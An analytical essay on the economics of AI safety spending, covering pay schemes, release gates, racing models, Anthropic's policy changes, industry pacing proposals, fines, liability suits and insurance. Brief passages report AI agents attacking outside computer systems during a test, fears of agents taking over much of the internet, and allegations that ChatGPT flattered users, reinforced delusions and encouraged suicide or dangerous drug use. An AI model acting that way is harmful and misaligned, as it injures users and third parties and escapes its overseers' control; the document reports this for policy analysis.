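### Pay, reporting lines and release gates

Microsoft announced in 2024 that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in meeting the company's security plans and milestones. Such a scheme rewards executives for work they finish this year, so they don't have to wait for an attack to show that the work was worthwhile. But executives who help set the milestones can choose easy ones, such as having every employee complete a training course. The multitask problem can also reappear within security, as staff finish the listed tasks and neglect a new, unlisted weakness.

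Delayed pay addresses the time horizon more directly. If the division head in the first example could collect 1% of the year-6 saving after leaving, it would be worth about $16,900 to her today, more than the $10,000 she gives up. But nobody can observe a prevented loss. A company could instead hold back part of her bonus for six years and cancel it after a serious accident. If the yearly chance of an accident is 2%, however, she has an 89% chance of collecting the money even if she does nothing about safety. She would also have a reason to keep an accident quiet until the payment date.

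The injury study suggests charging managers for risk while they are still in the job, as workers' compensation does. If the finance department charged the manager's division just over $400,000 a year until it adopted the $1 million programme, the avoided charges would cover the programme's cost within three years at a 10% discount rate. But she could also reduce the charge by disputing the risk estimate, so someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the charge would have to set it.

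An independent reporting line lets testers take their findings to a risk committee or the board without going through the manager whose launch they might delay. Rakova and colleagues found that some practitioners' concerns were heard only because the practitioners were senior. A product manager can still undermine independent testers by giving them access late, withholding information or influencing who is chosen to lead testing. The testers are also biased towards caution, because they will take the blame for an accident but not for lost sales. The committee should therefore see the cost of any delay beside the test results.

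A release gate prevents a launch until the system passes certain checks. Most of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees wanted compulsory reviews before new features went out, and participants in a related workshop wanted a veto that nobody could overrule. Because the gate is a rule, it applies even if nobody has put a value on the harm prevented.

But engineers under pressure will look for ways around it. At one company that Repenning and Sterman studied, managers introduced a new development process with formal reviews at each stage but left the deadlines tight. "We had a due date and we did whatever it took to hit it," an engineer said. A team can also split a large change into updates too small to need a review, or call a launch a pilot. Rakova and colleagues interviewed one person who often had to remind coworkers that prototypes built for particular regions were not meant for wider use.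 Even a team that follows the rules can submit its product a week before launch, leaving time for only a superficial check.

Some launches will be urgent enough to justify an exception, so most companies will want someone to be able to override the gate. They could require that person to sign a dated explanation, which would stay on file after she left. This would put her professional reputation at stake, and the finance executives said that reputation mattered more than bonuses. The obvious way to evade this rule is to have a large committee sign instead, so that no one person is clearly responsible.

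## Harm that falls on others and the pressure of competition

Release gates and delayed bonuses can bring managers' decisions closer to the company's interest, but that interest may still differ from everyone else's. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could spend $2 billion on a programme that cuts the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Society's expected gain is 0.001 × $20 trillion, or $20 billion, which is ten times the cost. The developer's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected gain is at most 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. That is half the cost, so a finance director who considers only the owners' return would have good reason to reject the programme.

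In general, the most that the owners can gain is

(p₀ − p₁) × min(L, W)

where L is the total damage and W is the value of the company. A start-up worth $10 billion would gain at most $10 million from the same reduction in risk, so the companies with the least to lose have the least reason to pay.

The developer will still buy some safety. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and each $2 billion halves whatever risk remains.

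| Round of spending | Chance of disaster afterwards | Most the owners gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $2 billion | 0.5% | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| Second | 0.25% | $2.5 billion | $50 billion |
| Third | 0.125% | $1.25 billion | $25 billion |
| Sixth | 0.016% | $0.16 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Seventh | 0.008% | $0.08 billion | $1.6 billion |

The owners stop after the second round, while society would want six. The developer spends a third of the ideal amount and leaves 16 times as much risk as six rounds would. A company can therefore justify every dollar of a very large safety budget to its shareholders and still spend far too little for society.

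### Jones's estimate of what society should spend

The sums above are invented. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tried to estimate how much a whole economy should spend, counting only the risk that AI kills everyone. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

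In Jones's model, society divides its income for ten years between consumption and reducing the risk of a disaster, which then either happens or doesn't. The baseline assumes that the risk is 1% if society spends nothing, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. It gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, society does best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, about $13,000 per person a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

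| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra present-day population, with lives twice as valuable | 29.5% |

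The best amount to spend can also be zero. In Jones's baseline, people would pay about 60% of a year's GDP to remove the removable part of the risk. Jones multiplies this share by the effectiveness of spending (0.5) and the number of years (10), which gives 3. If the product were below 1, even the first dollar would cost more than it is worth. With a starting risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and society should spend nothing.

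Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including starting risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending nothing was best in 33% of the runs, and spending at least 1% of GDP in 65%. These results depend on the ranges he chose, so the percentages of runs aren't probabilities that society should spend such sums. The value of a life comes from long regulatory practice, but nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar removes. The result is very sensitive to that number. The model also takes AI development as given, so it leaves out the option of slowing that development.

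Even so, the large figures don't depend on unusual moral views. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if the distant future is given no special weight.

AI executives have a personal reason to prevent such a disaster, because they would die in it too. But if a company has 5,000 employees and each life is valued at $10 million, the employees' lives add only $50 billion to the $1 trillion that the owners could lose. Nearly all the benefit of preventing the disaster still goes to people outside the company. Jones calls the externalities of AI developers' actions "huge" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

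### How a race reduces safety

A developer that cares about outsiders may still cut its safety work if it fears that a rival will overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

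A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if it wins, which it does with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance when

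s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

If skill matters more, a team gains less by cutting corners. At μ = 2, two completely hostile teams would also choose full safety. However, information can increase the danger. With two hostile teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. This complicates the case for developers publishing more about their AI models, although the result concerns knowledge of capabilities, and a report on safeguards might have a different effect.

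A company could plausibly have high enmity because its owners' losses are limited. If coming second would make its shares almost worthless, the owners would lose about as much from a rival's success as from a disaster.

The racing argument applies to a particular budget only if its premises hold, and the first is that safety slows a company down. The AI Index survey's figures on launch times suggest that it often doesn't. Anthropic (2026) similarly reports that it introduced its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at reasonable cost. The premise is much more convincing for research that takes chips away from training new models, or for a safety test that delays the release of a finished one.

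For safety spending to put a company at a competitive disadvantage, its rivals must also decline to follow. The evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one in 2023. But *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that no developer paused when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training that same year. Companies seem much more willing to copy safeguards they can afford than to stop training.

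The final premise is that leading is worth the danger. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and says that developers must outpace competitors to profit from that spending. But the race in the model has one winner and one prize, while several developers sell AI systems today and customers can switch between them. A company that fell six weeks behind would normally lose some sales. It might lose much more if self-improving AI gave the leader a permanent advantage, so the premise depends partly on a forecast about the technology.

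### When competition increases safety spending

Competition can have the opposite effect on ordinary faults. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each firm then negotiates a fee, decides how much safety training to add for its own use, and competes for customers. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the firm, not the provider, suffers the penalty or the damage to its reputation.

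More training reduces these accidents, with diminishing returns. The curve is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's, but Tsoy adds competition. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more holidays, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The agency counts the sales it takes from rivals as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when a customer switches agencies.

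Each firm therefore aims for more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The benefit it sees from lower costs exceeds the benefit to the industry by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and γ = 0.5, this factor is about 2.3. The safety level rises more slowly because of diminishing returns. If the accident rate is inversely proportional to the amount of training, the level is the square root of 2.3, or about 1.5 times what the industry would choose jointly.

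Consumers also benefit when costs fall, so this doesn't mean the firms spend too much. With the same numbers, their safety level is about 3% below the one that would maximise the total of profits and consumers' benefits, even without counting the harm that accidents do to consumers. More competition doesn't always increase safety, because extra rivals reduce each firm's profits and therefore the amount worth spending on safety.

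Tsoy finds that a provider may underinvest because others capture part of the benefit. Suppose a provider could spend $3 million on training that would save each of five agencies $1 million. Together, the agencies would gladly pay $3 million to save $5 million. But each negotiates its own fee, and if the provider can obtain only half the savings, it will earn $2.5 million and lose $500,000. Tsoy also finds that a provider invests more if it charges subscriptions than if it charges by use, because usage fees discourage firms from using the model.

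Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and has only one provider, so it doesn't contradict the racing model, in which a disaster ends the game and there are no customers to punish smaller faults. An airline can reasonably argue that a more reliable chatbot will win business from competitors, but a developer can't rely on the same argument to justify research into controlling future models.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

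Anthropic once promised to accept a serious competitive disadvantage even if its rivals didn't. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

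Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed that commitment. It separates the protections Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do from a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry. The company now publishes safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and grades its own progress toward them. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

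One reason Anthropic gave was that its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't establish that it was high. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest protections, such as security against the most capable state hackers. The research organisation RAND described that level of security as "currently not possible".

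The company also used the racing argument, saying that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

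This fits the prediction that a company will drop costly safety measures when its rivals don't adopt them. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because the ambiguous tests and unattainable security would have been problems even without competitors.

The racing model only conditionally supports the claim that a lone pause makes the world less safe. With μ = 1 and complete hostility, if one of three identical teams drops out, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50%, because the remaining two have less reason to cut corners. If one of two teams instead stays in the race and binds itself to full safety, and the other team knows this, the other team's best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, since it can now win without taking such large risks. The chance of disaster then falls from 50% to about 12%.

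But these results assume that the other team also fears a disaster. If a rival takes no precautions regardless of what others do, the safe team never wins and its restraint does not prevent a disaster. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if its competitors are more reckless than it is and its example does not change their behavior. Felstead observes that every developer might believe it is more careful than the others, in which case each will conclude that it should keep going.

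Anthropic's preferred answer to the race to the bottom is a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He concedes that the strategy works better for a leading company, and that leading also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic thereby pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, which is a bad trade if even the best available safety is inadequate.

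### The call to slow the whole industry

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the AI industry slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of development. AI had begun to speed up work on its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

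His plan has three steps. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He distinguishes this "pacing" from a halt because companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe.

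The evaluators are the only part of the proposal that Anthropic committed to on its own. The slower pace depends on other companies, which follows the same reasoning as the February change. But Anthropic has sometimes held back by itself. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that the company limited the release of its Mythos model earlier in the year because of its hacking abilities. A company gives up less by restricting one product than by stopping work on the next, but the example shows that competition doesn't rule out all unilateral restraint.

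Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. But Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, because AI can help build its successor inside a company without any public release.

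Critics disagree about whether the plan goes too far or not far enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that heavy rules would protect established companies from new ones that can't afford to comply. Mills quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who doesn't believe companies can scale AI safely and wants them to stop using their vast computing power to improve models.

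Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to let someone else set the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea. A leading company would profit from a limit that kept every company in its current position, but it would also be right to want one if the danger is real. Anthropic's staff face a similar dilemma. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team, wrote that safety researchers feel their companies are trapped. If the researchers stop, less conscientious people may replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

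### What joint standards could fix

A joint standard can make some unprofitable safety programmes profitable. Suppose there are three developers, each worth $1 trillion, and a disaster caused by any of them would destroy all three. Each can pay $2 billion to cut the chance of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A company that acts alone spends $2 billion to reduce its expected loss by $1 billion. If all three act, the chance falls by 0.3 points, so each reduces its expected loss by $3 billion for the same $2 billion. None of them loses customers to a faster rival, because they all accept the same delay.

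Each company would do better still if the other two paid and it didn't, because it would gain $2 billion at no expense. The agreement therefore needs a way to catch cheats. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem of detecting them with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could help because they would see the training, but only in companies that let them in and don't control what they report.

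Competition law is another obstacle in the United States. An agreement between competitors to limit output is usually illegal whatever its purpose, and a joint pause looks like one. Felstead explains that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, monitoring and penalties for leaving, would also prove an unlawful agreement. Safety may not be a defence, because the Supreme Court rejected that argument when a society of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public.

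The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. A formal pact between developers carries the most risk, while a company that pauses on its own makes no agreement. As a middle option, each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and trigger pauses. A law that required developers to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the problem. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that the fear of prosecution could also discourage milder cooperation, such as joint testing and sharing information. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies, though, because they could use it to cover ordinary collusion.

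The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the nearest thing to a joint standard so far. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. Audits could therefore range from thorough to superficial and still satisfy the accord.

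The accord may still help someone at a signatory company get money for an outside evaluation, because the company has now publicly promised one. But it doesn't slow anyone down. Trump had rejected slowing down earlier in the month, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's president also dismissed Amodei's proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook". American companies bound by a standard that applied only to them would still fear being overtaken, though how much delay they could accept would depend on the length of their lead.

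For ordinary faults, a minimum standard might even benefit the industry. In Tsoy's model, a moderate requirement can raise total profits by making the provider invest in safety that customer firms wanted but couldn't secure by negotiating separately. An overly strict requirement could drive the provider out of the market.

Companies acting in their owners' interest will agree to programmes to prevent catastrophes only if the benefit to the industry is at least as large as the cost. If each of the three developers' programmes cost $4 billion instead of $2 billion, a joint agreement would leave each company $1 billion worse off, although each programme would still be worth $20 billion to society. The companies would have no financial reason to sign unless a government paid part of the cost, required the work, or made them liable for more of the harm.

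## Liability, regulation and insurance as reasons to spend

Courts, regulators and insurers can turn harm to outsiders into a cost for the company that causes it. Suppose a software firm sells an AI agent that manages other businesses' records. Each year the agent has a 5% chance of deleting some of those records, which would cost the businesses $10 million. Spending $300,000 on testing would cut that chance to 1%. If the firm never has to compensate anyone, the testing saves it nothing.

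If its customers can sue and recover all their losses, testing cuts the firm's expected damages from $500,000 to $100,000 a year, a saving larger than the cost of the testing. A law that requires the testing can impose a cost before anything goes wrong. If inspectors catch one offender in five each year and fine it $2 million, skipping the tests costs $400,000 a year on average. An insurer also charges in advance. If it sets premiums at 1.3 times expected losses, it would charge the firm $650,000 a year without testing and $130,000 with it. The firm would see that $520,000 difference in its accounts every year, even if no accident ever happened. It couldn't also count the avoided damages as a saving, since the insurer would be paying those.

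These calculations all depend on enforcement. If customers recover only a quarter of what they lose, testing saves the firm $100,000 in damages and is no longer worth its cost. Air Canada paid nothing to passengers who believed its chatbot and then gave up on getting their money back.

### What the maximum fines amount to

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Steptoe's *What Are the Risks in Case of Non-Compliance* (2024). The limit is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities wrong information. The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can be fined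 up to 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Large developers can incur penalties for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report a serious incident or breaking their own published safety framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier bill would instead have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

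| Breach | Maximum for a developer with €60 billion in revenue | Maximum for a deployer with €10 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU: banned practice | €4.2 billion | €700,000 |
| EU: most other obligations | €1.8 billion | €300,000 |
| EU: wrong information to authorities | €600 million | €100,000 |
| California: SB 53, per violation | $1 million | Not covered |

A developer of this size could justify a €50 million compliance programme if it lowered the chance of the €1.8 billion fine by 2.8 percentage points. The small deployer would need a 20-point reduction to justify spending €60,000, and no reduction could justify spending more than €300,000, its maximum fine. Both fines are maximums, and the regulator has to keep fines proportionate, so a realistic estimate of either fine would be lower.

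California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation adds little to the financial case for spending on safety. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts Anthropic's revenue in July 2026 at an annual rate of more than $65 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine is also small relative to the harm the law addresses. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one of more than $1 billion in damage, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which is over a thousand times the maximum fine. A developer might be fined for several violations, but it would probably still worry more about the bad publicity than the fines.

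Fast growth also weakens the European fines, because they are based on the previous year's turnover. Weiss Ratings puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 at roughly $9 billion, so its actual revenue for the year was presumably lower. A 3% fine in 2026 would then be less than $270 million, or about 0.4% of the company's annualized revenue by July.

Fines under the Act can be harshest, relative to revenue, for companies in the middle. The 2026 amendments (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*) extended the lower-amount rule to "small mid-caps", which are slightly too big to count as medium-sized, but not for banned practices. A small mid-cap with €100 million in revenue could therefore owe at most €3 million for most breaches but up to €35 million, over a third of its revenue, for a banned practice. A company with €200 million in revenue that is too big for the rule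 could owe €15 million for an ordinary breach, or 7.5% of its revenue, while the giant's limit is 3%. A finance director therefore needs to know the company's category before estimating its expected fines.

### A ban can cost more than a fine

A regulator can also order a company to stop selling. The EU's AI Office can restrict a system that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can charge a company that ignores its orders up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the developer in the table that is about €8.2 million a day, so the payments would take seven months to exceed the €1.8 billion fine.

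Suppose a fifth of this developer's revenue comes from the EU. Losing access to that market for eight weeks would cost it about €1.8 billion in sales, as much as the fine, although it would save some of the cost of serving those customers. A small supplier of hiring software with €10 million in annual revenue, 60% of it from the EU, would lose €6 million in sales if it were shut out for a year. That is 20 times its maximum fine for most breaches.

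This argument is weaker for a deployer that doesn't sell AI. If a regulator made a furniture shop switch off its chatbot, the shop would answer more phone calls, but it could still sell furniture. Safety work also doesn't always protect market access. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer because it would not loosen its restrictions.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces the clearest legal exposure over harm to users. In February 2026, San Francisco's Superior Court coordinated twelve suits against the company. The motion for coordination, as summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), describes eight of the suits, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal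 thoughts, and that OpenAI designed it to please users and rushed its release without adequate safety testing.

Others have sued since. In May, the parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19 of an accidental overdose, alleged that ChatGPT had coached him to combine dangerous drugs. OpenAI replied that Nelson had used a version that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that its safeguards have improved, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026). Victims' families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. In late November, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the amended Florida State suits, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI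 Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, claiming that the company knowingly concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to protect children. Their demands include penalties, damages, the profits from young users who came to harm, and changes to how ChatGPT works, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They also want to stop OpenAI developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these share human values. An OpenAI spokesman told The Verge that no system is perfect but that the company had introduced protections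 for different ages and would keep improving them (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

Courts have decided little so far, and they haven't ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. In April a federal judge let a suit over a murder and suicide continue alongside a related state case, but the ruling was about whether the two cases overlapped, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. An earlier suit, against the chatbot company Character.AI, survived the first attempt to dismiss it, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. Lawyers disagree about what that court held. National Law Review reports that it treated the chatbot as a product, while the Mondaq article describes the question as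 still open. The answer matters because product liability law traditionally doesn't cover services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service.

The nearest precedent is a social media case in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded millions of dollars. In June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, though Meta expects to win on appeal. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) explains that the judge distinguished the apps' design from users' posts, for which federal law protects the companies. Plaintiffs suing AI companies can make the same distinction.

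For a large developer, court-ordered changes could cost more than damages. If a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue faced twelve suits, each with a 30% chance of ending in a $20 million award, its expected damages would be $72 million, or 0.12% of revenue. A court order that restricted young users and cut revenue by 1% would cost $600 million a year. But any of these outcomes may be years away, and a manager who expects to leave in three years may give them less weight.

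Liability can also discourage the testing it is supposed to encourage. If staff record a danger and the company releases the model anyway, their report may become the plaintiffs' best evidence. A company can respond by fixing what its testers find or by asking them to write less down. A request for a testing budget should therefore include money to fix the faults that testers find.

Most companies face different claims. Insurance Journal (2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose 137% between 2024 and 2025, but 23% of the cases were patent and copyright disputes, which better refund answers would not have prevented. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar firm seeking more than $110 million from Google, is a closer example for a company worried about wrong answers. *The coverage gap* (aicentral) reports the firm's claim that Google's AI search summaries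 included a made-up lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general, and that frightened customers cancelled $25 million of business in 2024.

### Companies that cannot pay for the worst outcome

A company can't lose more in damages than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. The $70,000 they couldn't pay gives them no extra reason to be careful. Shavell argues that this can affect both whether a company takes on a risky activity and how safely it does so. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even when it shouldn't build one, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

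How much the problem matters depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and $5 million of safeguards would cut that chance to 0.5%. The safeguards would prevent $15 million of harm on average, but how much the company gains from them depends on its assets.

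| Company's assets | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| $300 million | $4.5 million | $6 million |
| $500 million | $7.5 million | $10 million |
| $1 billion | $15 million | $20 million |

Under strict liability, the company buys the safeguards only if it has at least $333 million to lose. Under negligence, $250 million is enough, because safeguards that meet the legal standard remove its liability, whereas under strict liability they only make an accident less likely. Shavell proves that, in general, companies begin to take proper care under negligence when their assets are still smaller than the harm they could do. But his model assumes that courts know how much care is proper. Nobody has settled how much is proper for a chatbot talking to a suicidal teenager, so an AI company can't be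 sure that a particular safeguard would protect it from liability.

A lack of assets also discourages companies from buying insurance. If a person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A government could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to improve care only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Otherwise it can reduce care. An electricity company that could lose $200 million of its own money might pay for extra safety inspections, then drop them once an insurer had to cover the first $1 billion of damage.

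Shavell considers other remedies, each with a drawback. Requiring a minimum level of assets would shut out small companies that could pay for the average harm they cause but not the worst case. Making parent companies liable helps only if they have money and can control what the subsidiary does. Direct regulation doesn't depend on a company's wealth, but the regulator has to know which safeguards to demand.

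### How insurers could reward safety

An insurer that can tell how careful a company is can charge careful companies less, or refuse to pay claims unless the company keeps certain safeguards in place, such as human approval for any refund above $500. Either would help show the benefit of safety spending, which is otherwise hard to see because the accidents it prevents never happen. A division head who funds a safety programme in January could show a lower premium at the next renewal, while she is still in the job.

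Shavell notes that an insurer can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device but may struggle to tell how well the company trains its operators. With AI, an insurer could confirm that the agent can't issue large refunds alone and could test how often it makes mistakes. The insurer would have more trouble learning whether the three people reading the chatbot's conversations were paying attention. A company that wants a discount may therefore prefer controls that an insurer can check over review that catches more errors.

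### What insurers are doing

So far, most insurance cover for AI depends little on how carefully a company manages the risk. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports an estimate by the broker Aon that over 90% of the AI risks insurers cover are "silent", meaning that an ordinary policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. The price of such a policy is unlikely to reflect how a company tests its chatbot.

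Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. In 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most US commercial insurers use, introduced three optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest excludes claims for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Another excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third excludes injury and damage from a company's products or finished work. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. Insurance Journal reports that it extends to claims over a company's own AI policies and procedures, so it could leave a firm uninsured against complaints about its risk programme.

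Nobody knows how many policies contain these clauses. The Verisk executive who helped write them told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions it had proposed. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has written to insurers calling AI exclusions a "backward step" and will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposes them. Marsh has a commercial interest in this because it makes money by arranging cover, but its clients could put significant pressure on insurers.

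An exclusion may encourage care more than silent cover does, because a company that has to pay for its own accidents has a reason to prevent them. But if the company can't pay, its victims lose the money an insurer would have provided, and the company still takes too little care.

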